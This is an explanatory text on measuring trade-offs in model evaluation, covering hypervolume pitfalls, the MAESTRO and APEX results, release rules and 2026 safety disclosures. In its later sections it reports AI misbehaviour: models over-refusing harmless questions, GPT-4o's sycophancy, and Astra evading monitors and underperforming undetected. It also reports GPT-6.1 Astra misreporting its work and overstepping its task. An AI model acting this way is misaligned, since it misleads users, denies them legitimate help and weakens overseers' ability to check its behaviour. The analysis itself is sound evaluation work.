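A and C have the same hypervolume, although C gives users the opposite of what they want. Hypervolume depends only on which settings exist, not on which one a user receives. Poor settings also don't lower it, so a method with one excellent setting and ten terrible ones has the same hypervolume as a method with the excellent setting alone.

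B has a perfect preference gap because it gives everyone the same answers whatever weighting they state. Lee and colleagues warn about this and advise reading the gap together with the worst-served score and the front. A and C also have equal gaps, so the gap doesn't show whether a method serves its users well or badly.

The mean inner product does penalise C, but an average can hide a group of users whom the method serves poorly. The worst-served score reveals that group, though a low score at some weighting may mean only that no method can do well there. If humour scores never exceed 1 while helpfulness scores reach 3, users who want humour will look badly served by every method. A fairer measure would be how far each method falls below the best score that any of the methods achieved at the same weighting.

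### Moving the reference point

In the table, B has a larger hypervolume than A. Moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (−0.5, −0.5) reverses this:

$$\text{from } (0,0): \quad A = 2(0.9 \times 0.2) - 0.2^2 = 0.32, \qquad B = 0.6^2 = 0.36$$

$$\text{from } (-0.5,-0.5): \quad A = 2(1.4 \times 0.7) - 0.7^2 = 1.47, \qquad B = 1.1^2 = 1.21$$

The subtraction removes the overlap between A's two rectangles. A overtakes B once the reference point falls below about −0.07 on both objectives. Moving the point further away adds a strip along each side of the covered area, and the length of each strip depends on the method's best score on one objective. Moving it away therefore shifts the advantage from methods with balanced settings to methods with extreme ones.

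The distance of the reference point also changes the percentage gap in hypervolume between two methods. A's hypervolume is 21 per cent larger than B's when the reference point is (−0.5, −0.5), but only 5 per cent larger when it is (−10, −10). A reported percentage improvement in hypervolume therefore means little without the reference point.

Rescaling an objective can also change how methods rank. If the evaluator multiplies one objective and its reference value by 10, every hypervolume grows tenfold and the ranking stays the same. Rankings based on weighted scores can change. Multiplying the first objective by 10 raises A's worst-served score to 0.9 and leaves B's at 0.6, so A now leads B on that measure instead of trailing it.

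A curved rescaling can also reverse the order of the hypervolumes. If the evaluator takes the square root of every score and keeps the reference point at (0, 0), A's hypervolume becomes 0.65 and B's 0.60. Evaluators make similar choices in practice. Lee and colleagues score humour with a classifier's logit (its raw output), but they could equally have used its probability, which is a curved function of the logit.

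Many papers derive the reference point from their own results. Lee and colleagues take the lowest score that any method obtained on each objective at any weighting, then subtract a tenth of the range:

$$\text{reference} = \text{lowest} - 0.1 \times (\text{highest} - \text{lowest})$$

This guarantees that every setting's rectangle has some area, but it makes each method's hypervolume depend on the other methods in the comparison. With only A and B, the rule puts the reference point at (0.13, 0.13), and B has the larger hypervolume, 0.22 to A's 0.10. Adding a much worse third method that scores (−0.3, −0.3) moves the reference point to (−0.42, −0.42). A then has the larger hypervolume, 1.25 to B's 1.04, even though neither A nor B has changed.

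Hypervolumes from two papers that use such a rule are therefore not comparable, even if the papers use the same model, prompts and scorers. A developer who wants to compare a new method with published ones needs the published score vectors to compute all the hypervolumes from one reference point. Repeating the calculation from a closer and a more distant point is also worthwhile. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should report that the fronts cross and show where.

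### The case of MAESTRO

Lee and colleagues evaluate their own method, MAESTRO, more thoroughly than most. They train one model, built on LLaMA-2-7B, with the weighting in the prompt. During training, the method shifts towards the weightings on which the model currently scores worst, because no fixed choice of weightings suited every pair of objectives. Training mostly on balanced weightings worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but made the front collapse for humour and helpfulness.

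The tests covered conversations from two datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and summaries of Reddit posts. A separate reward model scored each objective, and the evaluation used eleven weightings in steps of 10 per cent. In one example, the model is asked which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it adds advice about laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it declines to answer. The model's answers barely changed when the team gave it the same kind of instructions before this training, so its ability to follow a weighting came from the training.

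These are the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, averaged over five training seeds. The last column is the score of the best-served preference, calculated by adding the gap to the worst-served score.

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Worst-served | Gap | Best-served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups (merged experts) | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.03 | 2.33 |
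| Bone Soups (experts trained on mixed rewards, then merged) | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.00 | **2.41** |
| RiC (target scores in the prompt) | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| Panacea (weighting built into the parameters) | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| MAESTRO | **10.59** | **1.32** | **0.76** | **1.16** | 1.92 |

MAESTRO leads on all four of the paper's measures, and its lead in hypervolume is about ten times the standard error. But the gap between its best- and worst-served users is small partly because its best-served users score lower than those of Bone Soups. Bone Soups scores 2.41 at its best weighting, while MAESTRO never scores above 1.92. For humour and helpfulness, the highest scores are 2.49 for Bone Soups and 2.19 for MAESTRO. The best-served users are probably those who care about only one objective, since an expert can be trained for that objective alone. A developer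 with mostly such users might reasonably choose the merged experts.

Panacea has the second-smallest gap but also the lowest mean inner product. Its users get similar scores partly because no user gets a very high score.

On summaries, the objectives were a good summary of the post and faithfulness to it. Each measure has a different winner:

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Worst-served | Gap |
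|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.27 | 1.96 |
| Bone Soups | 1.47 | 0.65 | **−0.18** | 2.26 |
| RiC | 1.32 | 0.33 | −0.24 | **1.32** |
| Panacea | 0.79 | **0.67** | −0.62 | 3.14 |
| MAESTRO | **1.48** | 0.60 | −0.28 | 2.15 |

MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives, as the paper concludes, but its lead over Bone Soups here is only 0.008, much smaller than the standard error of about 0.05. Panacea has the highest mean inner product and the lowest hypervolume. This could happen if it scores very well on one objective but stays close to the reference point on the other, which would make its rectangle long and thin.

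Lee and colleagues attribute the mixed results to a lack of conflict between the two objectives. They sampled answers from the model before reinforcement learning and counted how often the two reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, the rankings matched for only 26 per cent of pairs, so an answer that scored better on one objective usually scored worse on the other. For summaries they matched for 44 per cent, not far from the 50 per cent expected by chance. When the team replaced the summary reward model with another, MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point, and even separate models for each weighting spread out only slightly. A short front can therefore result from the objectives rather than a weakness of the method. The agreement rate can be checked quickly before training, but it is a rough test, because it was almost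 the same for the two reward models that produced the single point as for the two in the table.

The paper also claims that MAESTRO matches or exceeds models trained separately for each weighting. Those eleven models appear only in plots of the fronts, not in the five-seed results, so this claim has weaker support than the others.

All these scores come from the reward models used in training, which can overstate quality. As a check, Lee and colleagues rescored each method's existing harmlessness–helpfulness answers with new reward models. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets. RiC, which learns to reproduce target values of particular reward models, had a front well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. The paper shows these fronts only as plots, without recalculating the four measures, so the size of MAESTRO's remaining lead is uncertain. Lee and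 colleagues did not run this check for humour or summaries.

The new scorers also exposed a fault in one of the old ones. On HH-RLHF, when the weighting favoured harmlessness, models from every method refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals highly, but the new one scored them low. At those weightings, all the fronts got worse on both objectives. On a chart based only on the training rewards, over-refusal would have looked like harmlessness. Lee and colleagues therefore treat BeaverTails, where most prompts are harmful, as the cleaner comparison.

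### UniARM and APEX

Xie, Ban and colleagues report two of the same measures for UniARM, hypervolume and mean inner product. In their main safety test, the steering model and the Alpaca model that it steers both have 7 billion parameters, and the evaluation covers eleven weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 68.5 | 1.61 |
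| MOD (mixes the experts' word probabilities) | 88.7 | 2.36 |
| GenARM (one steering model per objective) | 97.7 | 1.78 |
| PARM (one steering model, separate parameters per objective) | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | **129.2** | **3.58** |

UniARM's hypervolume of 129 can't be compared directly with MAESTRO's 10.6 because the two papers use different reward models and reference points. Rewarded Soups, which appears in both, scores 68.5 in one and 8.8 in the other. Xie, Ban and colleagues define hypervolume relative to a reference point *z* but don't give its value with the definition. Their formula also assumes that lower values are better, although higher is better for their rewards. Anyone reproducing the numbers would need to settle both points first.

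The main reported gains over PARM are 18.5 per cent in hypervolume and 30.2 per cent in mean inner product. The second percentage depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the answers and their ranking unchanged, but it would raise the means from 3.58 and 2.75 to 13.58 and 12.75, reducing the gain to 6.5 per cent. Differences in points, with error bars, would be more informative.

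The paper is more useful for judging whether users get what they request. For one harmful prompt, PARM's answer scored 8.3 on helpfulness when helpfulness had all the weight and 11.1 when it had half. Hypervolume doesn't reveal such a reversal, because it doesn't depend on which weighting produced which scores. Plotting each objective's score against its stated weight would show the reversal, and the line should rise steadily if the method works. The plot should use averages over the whole test set, because a single prompt is weak evidence.

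*APEX* (2026) applies hypervolume to a different problem. It trains Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates images from text, on four objectives at once, and adjusts their weights during training. The result is one compromise model, which the paper compares with a model trained on fixed, equal weights. These are the scores from a single run of each:

| Model | Text accuracy | Human preference | Image quality | Aesthetics |
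|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

The reference point is the model before training. Each method has only one result, so its hypervolume is the product of its four gains, after dividing the last three scores by 26, 5 and 10 to put them on similar scales. APEX's product is 10.9 times as large. The paper says this "quantifies" Pareto dominance, but APEX doesn't dominate, because its text accuracy is 5 points lower.

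The figure of 10.9 depends heavily on the reference point. For a second comparison, the paper uses scores from early in training. Applying that point, and then zero, to the scores in the table gives very different ratios:

| Reference point | APEX's hypervolume as a multiple of fixed weights |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 10.9 |
| Scores early in training | 2.3 |
| Zero on every objective | 1.08 |

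For a single model, hypervolume is the product of its gains over the reference point, so small differences near that point have a large effect. The model trained with fixed weights improved aesthetics by only 0.12, so another 0.12 would have doubled its hypervolume and halved APEX's advantage. A model trained only on text accuracy had the highest text accuracy, 0.92, but its hypervolume is zero because its image quality and aesthetics fell slightly below their starting values. When only two models are being compared, the four separate changes are easier to understand than their product.

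The paper's own comparison from the early-training point gives a ratio of 3.2. This differs from 2.3 partly because the comparison combines ten checkpoints from each run. Those checkpoints show how training progressed, but a user of the final model can't choose among them.

### Unequal numbers of settings and unequal tuning

Adding a setting can raise a method's hypervolume but never lower it, so methods should be compared with the same number of settings. Even then, they may require very different amounts of computing time. In the MAESTRO experiment, eleven separately trained models used about 9 GPU-hours each, while MAESTRO covered all eleven weightings in 9 GPU-hours and Rewarded Soups in 19. With a budget of 19 GPU-hours, separate training could have offered only two settings. A developer may want to compare methods both at equal numbers of settings and at equal computing time, since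 the two comparisons measure different things.

Tuning can matter as much as the method. Bone Soups recommends a value of 0.6 for the setting that controls how its experts mix the rewards, but the front collapsed at this value in Lee and colleagues' tests, so they used 0.7. They also left out one step because the released code tunes it on data that overlaps with the training set. Both decisions are reasonable, but the method they tested differs slightly from the published one. Another method, MO-ODPO, produced a collapsed front when they ran it, even after they tried several settings. They attribute this to their set-up, since the original work used a larger model, trained it for longer and obtained a spread-out front. They also tested MAESTRO and Bone Soups at three learning rates, and MAESTRO had the better front at each, which strengthens that comparison.

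### Fronts drawn through noise

A chart can show an apparent trade-off where none exists. Suppose the stated weighting has no effect on a model, and the scores at each of its eleven settings contain independent random errors on two objectives. On average, three of the eleven settings will be undominated. A line through them must slope downwards, because among undominated settings a higher score on one objective always comes with a lower score on the other. The highest score on each objective will also be about 1.6 standard deviations too high, or 2.1 with 36 settings, which inflates the hypervolume.

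To avoid this, the evaluator can use half of the prompts to find the undominated settings and the other half to score them, as when choosing a checkpoint. To get error bars, the evaluator can bootstrap the difference in hypervolume between two methods, keeping the reference point fixed so that it doesn't add noise. Comparing training methods still requires training with several seeds.

### Lines between the dots

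Charts often join a method's dots with straight lines, as if the method could reach every point along them. In the earlier example, a line between A's two settings would raise its hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), from 0.32 to 0.57, well above B's 0.36. But the midpoint of that line, (0.55, 0.55), is worse than B's (0.6, 0.6) on both objectives. The usual formula for hypervolume avoids this problem by counting only the rectangles from tested settings, which gives the covered area a stepped edge.

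A's developer could reach the line by sending each request to one of the two models at random, which would put the average scores exactly on it. This would be acceptable for some objectives, but if the second objective is harmlessness, half of the dangerous requests would go to a model that scores only 0.2 on it, and the average would look balanced even though no single answer was. If the developer instead merged the two models' parameters, the merged model could land above or below the line, so it needs its own test.

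### Trade-offs that weighted sums cannot reach

Many of these methods train on a weighted sum of rewards, so they can miss some models on the front. Suppose three models are possible: P scores (0.9, 0.2), Q scores (0.2, 0.9) and R scores (0.5, 0.5). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. But R's weighted score is 0.5 for every weighting, while the better of P and Q always scores at least 0.55. Perfect training on a weighted sum would therefore never produce R. As the weight on the first objective passes 50 per cent, the result jumps from Q to P, however finely the weights are spaced.

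R lies in a dent in the front, short of the straight line between P and Q. B, at (0.6, 0.6), lies beyond that line and has the highest weighted score when the weight on the first objective is between 43 and 57 per cent. The points that some weighting can reach form the supported part of the front. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees for MAESTRO cover only this part, and that this limit applies to weighted sums in general. They also cite a 1997 result by Das and Dennis that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced points. A large gap in a plotted front may therefore still contain attainable points.

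If random switching between models is acceptable, dents don't matter for average scores, because switching between P and Q with equal probability gives (0.55, 0.55), which beats R. If every answer has to be reasonably good on both objectives, the developer may want R, and training needs a different rule to find it. Maximising the lower of the two scores would select R, which has 0.5 against 0.2 for the others. Maximising the product of the scores, which is similar to the reward OpenAI used for safe completions, would also select R, with 0.25 against 0.18.

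The measures also differ on R. Adding it to P and Q raises the hypervolume from 0.32 to 0.41. But if the method gives R to users who want equal weights, their weighted score falls from 0.55 to 0.50, and the mean inner product also falls. An evaluator who used only weighted scores would conclude that adding R made the method worse.

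## Deciding whether a trade-off is acceptable

A developer can measure a trade-off accurately and still not know whether to accept it. Suppose an update raises a model's helpfulness score by 10 points and lowers its reasoning score by 6. A larger test would make both figures more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the gain in helpfulness is worth the loss in reasoning. That depends on what people want from the model and whose wishes count.

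User preferences are only partial evidence of whether a trade-off is acceptable. A developer can show people answers from both models and count which they prefer. But someone who wants help with a weapon will prefer the model that complies, and the people the weapon might hurt aren't surveyed. Users may also like an answer that they later regret following.

### Three rules that choose three different models

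In this invented case, a developer can keep the old model or release one of three updates:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70 | 90 | 80 | 80.0 |
| A | 84 | 85 | 80 | 83.0 |
| B | 80 | 91 | 74 | 81.7 |
| C | 73 | 90 | 79 | 80.7 |

With a weighted total and equal weights, the developer releases A, which has the highest average. Suppose the developer instead sets floors of 65 for helpfulness, 88 for harmlessness and 70 for reasoning, which no gain elsewhere can buy off, and then takes the best average among the models that meet them. A fails on harmlessness and B wins. A limit on losses gives a different answer again. If no objective may fall by more than 2 points without a special review, only C can go out straight away, because A loses 5 points of harmlessness and B loses 6 of reasoning. (Real scores have error bars, so the lower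 end of the interval should clear the floor or the limit, as in a non-inferiority test.)

The weighted total always produces a ranking, and it requires the developer to state an exchange rate between objectives that other people can dispute. But a large enough gain on one objective can offset almost any loss on another. With equal weights, A's harmlessness could fall to 77 and A would still beat the old model. The result also depends on the weights. If harmlessness has more than 45 per cent of the weight and the other two objectives share the rest equally, B overtakes A. Above 58 per cent, A is worse than the old model. The choice between A and B can therefore depend on whether harmlessness gets 40 or 50 per cent of the weight, a difference few developers could justify.

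Floors suit harms that no amount of convenience should excuse, and they don't require anyone to decide how many points of helpfulness would offset a dangerous answer. But they don't count losses that leave a score above the floor, so B passes despite losing 6 points of reasoning. They can also block an improvement. If the old model's harmlessness were 85, an update that raised it to 87 would fail the floor of 88, and customers would keep the less safe model.

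A limit on losses protects people who rely on what the current model does well, and it catches damage to objectives for which nobody thought to set a minimum score. However, it uses the old model's scores as the standard, even where that model was too cautious or too permissive. Small permitted losses can also add up over several releases, so the developer should also compare each update with an older, fixed release. Reviewers can make exceptions for good reasons, but they may approve everything when a launch date is close. Recording each exception, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it, makes indiscriminate approval easier to notice.

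The rules work better together. A developer could set floors for the few most serious harms and loss limits for everything else, then use a weighted total to choose among the remaining models. In the example, the floors rule out A, and B goes to review because it exceeds the loss limit. The reviewers then have to decide whether gaining 10 points of helpfulness and 1 of harmlessness justifies losing 6 of reasoning. A company whose customers mostly draft letters might accept that loss, while a company that sells mathematics tutoring would probably release C.

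### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All of these rules assume that the important objectives have scores. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that did well on the company's tests but was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

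The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

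Before the release, OpenAI had this evidence:

| Source | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| A/B test with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was part of the release process yet. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress.

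The company therefore had to weigh good scores against the unease of a few experts. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said that decision was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a kind of rating the update had just added to the training reward. That part of the test was close to scoring the model with its own reward. No choice of weights, floors or loss limits would have helped, because sycophancy wasn't scored.

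OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that evening the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let more people test models before release and offer a choice of default personalities, since a single default couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. In the second post, it said it would change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes running an opt-in trial before launch, and explaining the known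 limitations of even small updates. It also committed to blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, on testers' judgment if necessary, even when the A/B results look good.

This last commitment is in effect a floor with no numerical threshold. It can catch a fault that no test covers, but experts can also have doubts about a good model. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell how many good releases the new policy would delay. A developer could find out by recording such doubts before every launch and checking later which were justified. Neither post gives a figure for how much more sycophantic the model became or how much it improved in other ways, so outsiders can't calculate the trade-off.

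### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This means it is harder for a person or another model to detect misbehaviour by reading Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary text.

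The overview gives no figure for the loss, but it does report a gain. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The loss may account for some of this gain, because if the flags depended on reading the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there would receive fewer of them. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and a monitor caught 80, while Astra misbehaved in 80 and the monitor caught 40. Flags would fall by half, but misbehaviour by only a fifth. OpenAI also reports better results on other alignment tests, so Astra may well behave better than Sol, but outsiders would need the monitor's detection rate for each model to judge by how much.

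OpenAI also claims a "Pareto improvement", in which Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. The overview gives no scores for this either, and the claim covers only those two objectives. Astra is not a Pareto improvement over Sol when monitorability is also counted.

Astra's system card, the longer document that accompanies the release, describes monitorability as "significantly lower" at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The news site Forkast, also reporting on the card, says that control over the chain of thought rose from 16.1 per cent in Sol to 60.9 per cent in Astra, and calls this an improvement. OpenAI lists the same ability among its reasons for concern, because a model that can control its written reasoning can keep evidence out of it. Even if the figures are right,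 they measure an ability that could help a model escape detection, and don't measure how much misbehaviour the monitors now miss.

Better measurements of Astra wouldn't resolve every objection to it. Some objections concern looped Transformers, an efficient design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's reasoning than about the precedent it set. They expected other companies to adopt the design and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Tests on Astra can't measure what its competitors will do, and people can reasonably disagree about how much responsibility OpenAI has for their choices.

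Later in September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" for anything to do with safety and alignment. The model improved on what OpenAI calls laziness. It was less inclined to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

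OpenAI seems to have applied a floor here, since Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and communication, and the gain in persistence didn't make up for it. The gain and the loss may share a cause, because a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle may also be more willing to get around one it should respect. Neither news report gives the model's scores or the level of the bar. The loss doesn't affect users because the model wasn't released, but if OpenAI published the bar, outsiders could check whether its released models met it.

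Anthropic's disclosures for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September 2026, are more specific about where the losses fell. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports the best result of any model so far on the company's automated test of alignment. The details are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, whose summary describes safety as broadly comparable to that of Claude Opus 5 and then lists changes in both directions:

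| Area | Opus 5.5 compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Slightly fewer harmless answers, mainly on illegal substances |
| Longer conversations about biological weapons | Better |
| Longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations | Worse |
| Child safety and mental health | Comparable |
| Election integrity | Slightly lower, within the margin of error |
| Political even-handedness | Slightly better |

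A reader can learn from this which abilities to check, but needs the actual rates, not words like "slightly", to calculate a loss. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results separately for harmful requests, harmless requests and longer conversations. If both cards used the same prompts and scorers, a reader could subtract one model's rates from the other's to find each loss. Counting negative flips would also require the individual answers.

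In the July card, Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but stated slightly more false facts. This can happen when a model attempts more questions. Suppose the old model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and answers "I don't know" to the other 30. A new model that gets 70 right and 14 wrong is more accurate, but it also gives four more false answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether users check its answers.

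### Who bears the loss

An average over all users can rise while a small group loses a great deal. If 95 per cent of requests improve by 1 point and the other 5 per cent, all in one less common language, get worse by 15, the overall score still rises:

$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 15 = +0.2 \text{ points}$$

A test that matches real use is also bad at detecting such a loss. Of 1,000 questions, only 50 would be in that language. If 20 per cent of those answers changed from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by 15 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about ±13 points. With 400 questions in the language, the interval would be about ±5 points. The evaluator should therefore include more questions from small groups than their share of real use, report each group separately, and weight the groups by their real share only when calculating the overall average.

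Chen and Jumelet's grammar tests, described earlier, show why language belongs among these groups. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that output quality varies by language, and the card covers three multilingual tests and two healthcare tests. Even if the model averaged well on both kinds, someone would still have to test it on medical questions in Swahili to know how well it answers them.

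Over-refusal can be just as concentrated. A nurse who asks what dose of a sedative is dangerous may word the question much as a poisoner would. Suppose questions about dangerous doses make up 2 per cent of harmless requests, and safety training raises the refusal rate on them from 5 to 40 per cent. The refusal rate across all harmless requests rises by only 0.7 points, so a developer might dismiss the change even though the model now refuses two in five legitimate questions about dangerous doses.

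Some safeguards are designed to restrict particular users more than others. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Astra can therefore refuse fewer harmless requests on average while refusing more from a pharmacist or security researcher flagged by mistake. To measure this, an evaluator needs to know how often OpenAI flags users by mistake and how often Astra refuses those users' requests.

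A model's test scores can differ greatly from the performance its users get. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards it uses in production, the model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often. In the released product, however, Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). This fallback is meant to prevent misuse, and it makes Opus 4.8's score the relevant one for most security work.

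Anthropic plans to give verified security professionals broader access, and organisations whose biological research is hindered by the safeguards can apply to a separate programme. Verification reduces the disruption for people who qualify, but it may help students and independent researchers without an institution less. Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards produce false alarms, and it has temporarily chosen a wider safety margin while it tries to reduce them. To measure the effect on legitimate users, an outsider would need to know what share of their requests the safeguards block, ideally by profession.

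A group can also suffer a loss without reporting it. People in distress may have given a thumbs-up to flattering answers from the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models showed a larger increase in errors when users mentioned feeling sad, and a person who doesn't notice an error can't complain about it. Letting users choose a personality, as OpenAI proposed, would help those who dislike flattery, but the users it harms most might choose a flattering personality.

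A developer can apply floors or loss limits to each group separately, which prevents a large majority's gains from offsetting a small group's losses. But if a loss in any group blocks an update, almost no update will pass, because with many groups some will show a loss by chance alone. A more practical approach is to name the groups most at risk before testing, retest any apparent loss on new questions, and send confirmed losses to review.

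### What a report should contain

A report should let readers with different priorities reach their own decision. Here is what it could include, using update B from the invented example and supposing that its reasoning test had 1,000 questions:

| Item | Entry for update B |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The previous release, tested again alongside the update |
| Metrics | All 14 that the developer ran, including those that didn't change |
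| Margins | 2 points on each objective, with the date on which the developer set them |
| Change and paired 95% interval | Helpfulness: +10.0 points (+7.5 to +12.5). Harmlessness: +1.0 (−0.5 to +2.5). Reasoning: −6.0 (−8.7 to −3.3) |
| Flips | Reasoning: 130 answers lost, 70 gained |
| Groups | Reasoning in English: −4 points on 800 questions. In Swahili: −14 points on 200 |
| Scorers | Reasoning: an answer key. Helpfulness: a judge model that played no part in training, in the same version for both models |
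| Settings | Prompts, chat template, temperature, length limit, reasoning effort, and which safeguards were on |
| Concerns without a score | Two of nine testers found the answers overconfident |
| Decision | Sent to review because reasoning fell by more than the margin, with the outcome and the reasons |

A reader can calculate from these entries that the update loses 0.6 points of reasoning for each point of helpfulness gained, and can see that Swahili speakers bear much of the loss. A mathematics tutor can weight the metrics differently and reject the update. The list of metrics has to be complete, because a developer who runs 30 tests and publishes the best 14 can make almost any model look good. The settings matter more as models become adjustable. Developers can choose how much effort Opus 5.5 puts into reasoning, as Help Net Security notes, so two people can get different scores from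 the same model.

Developers often have good reasons to keep test questions private, since some are dangerous and others would lose their value if future models trained on them. They can still number the questions and publish each one's language, subject and whether each model got it right. Outsiders could then count how many answers flipped between right and wrong, recalculate the intervals and look for groups that the developer had not considered.
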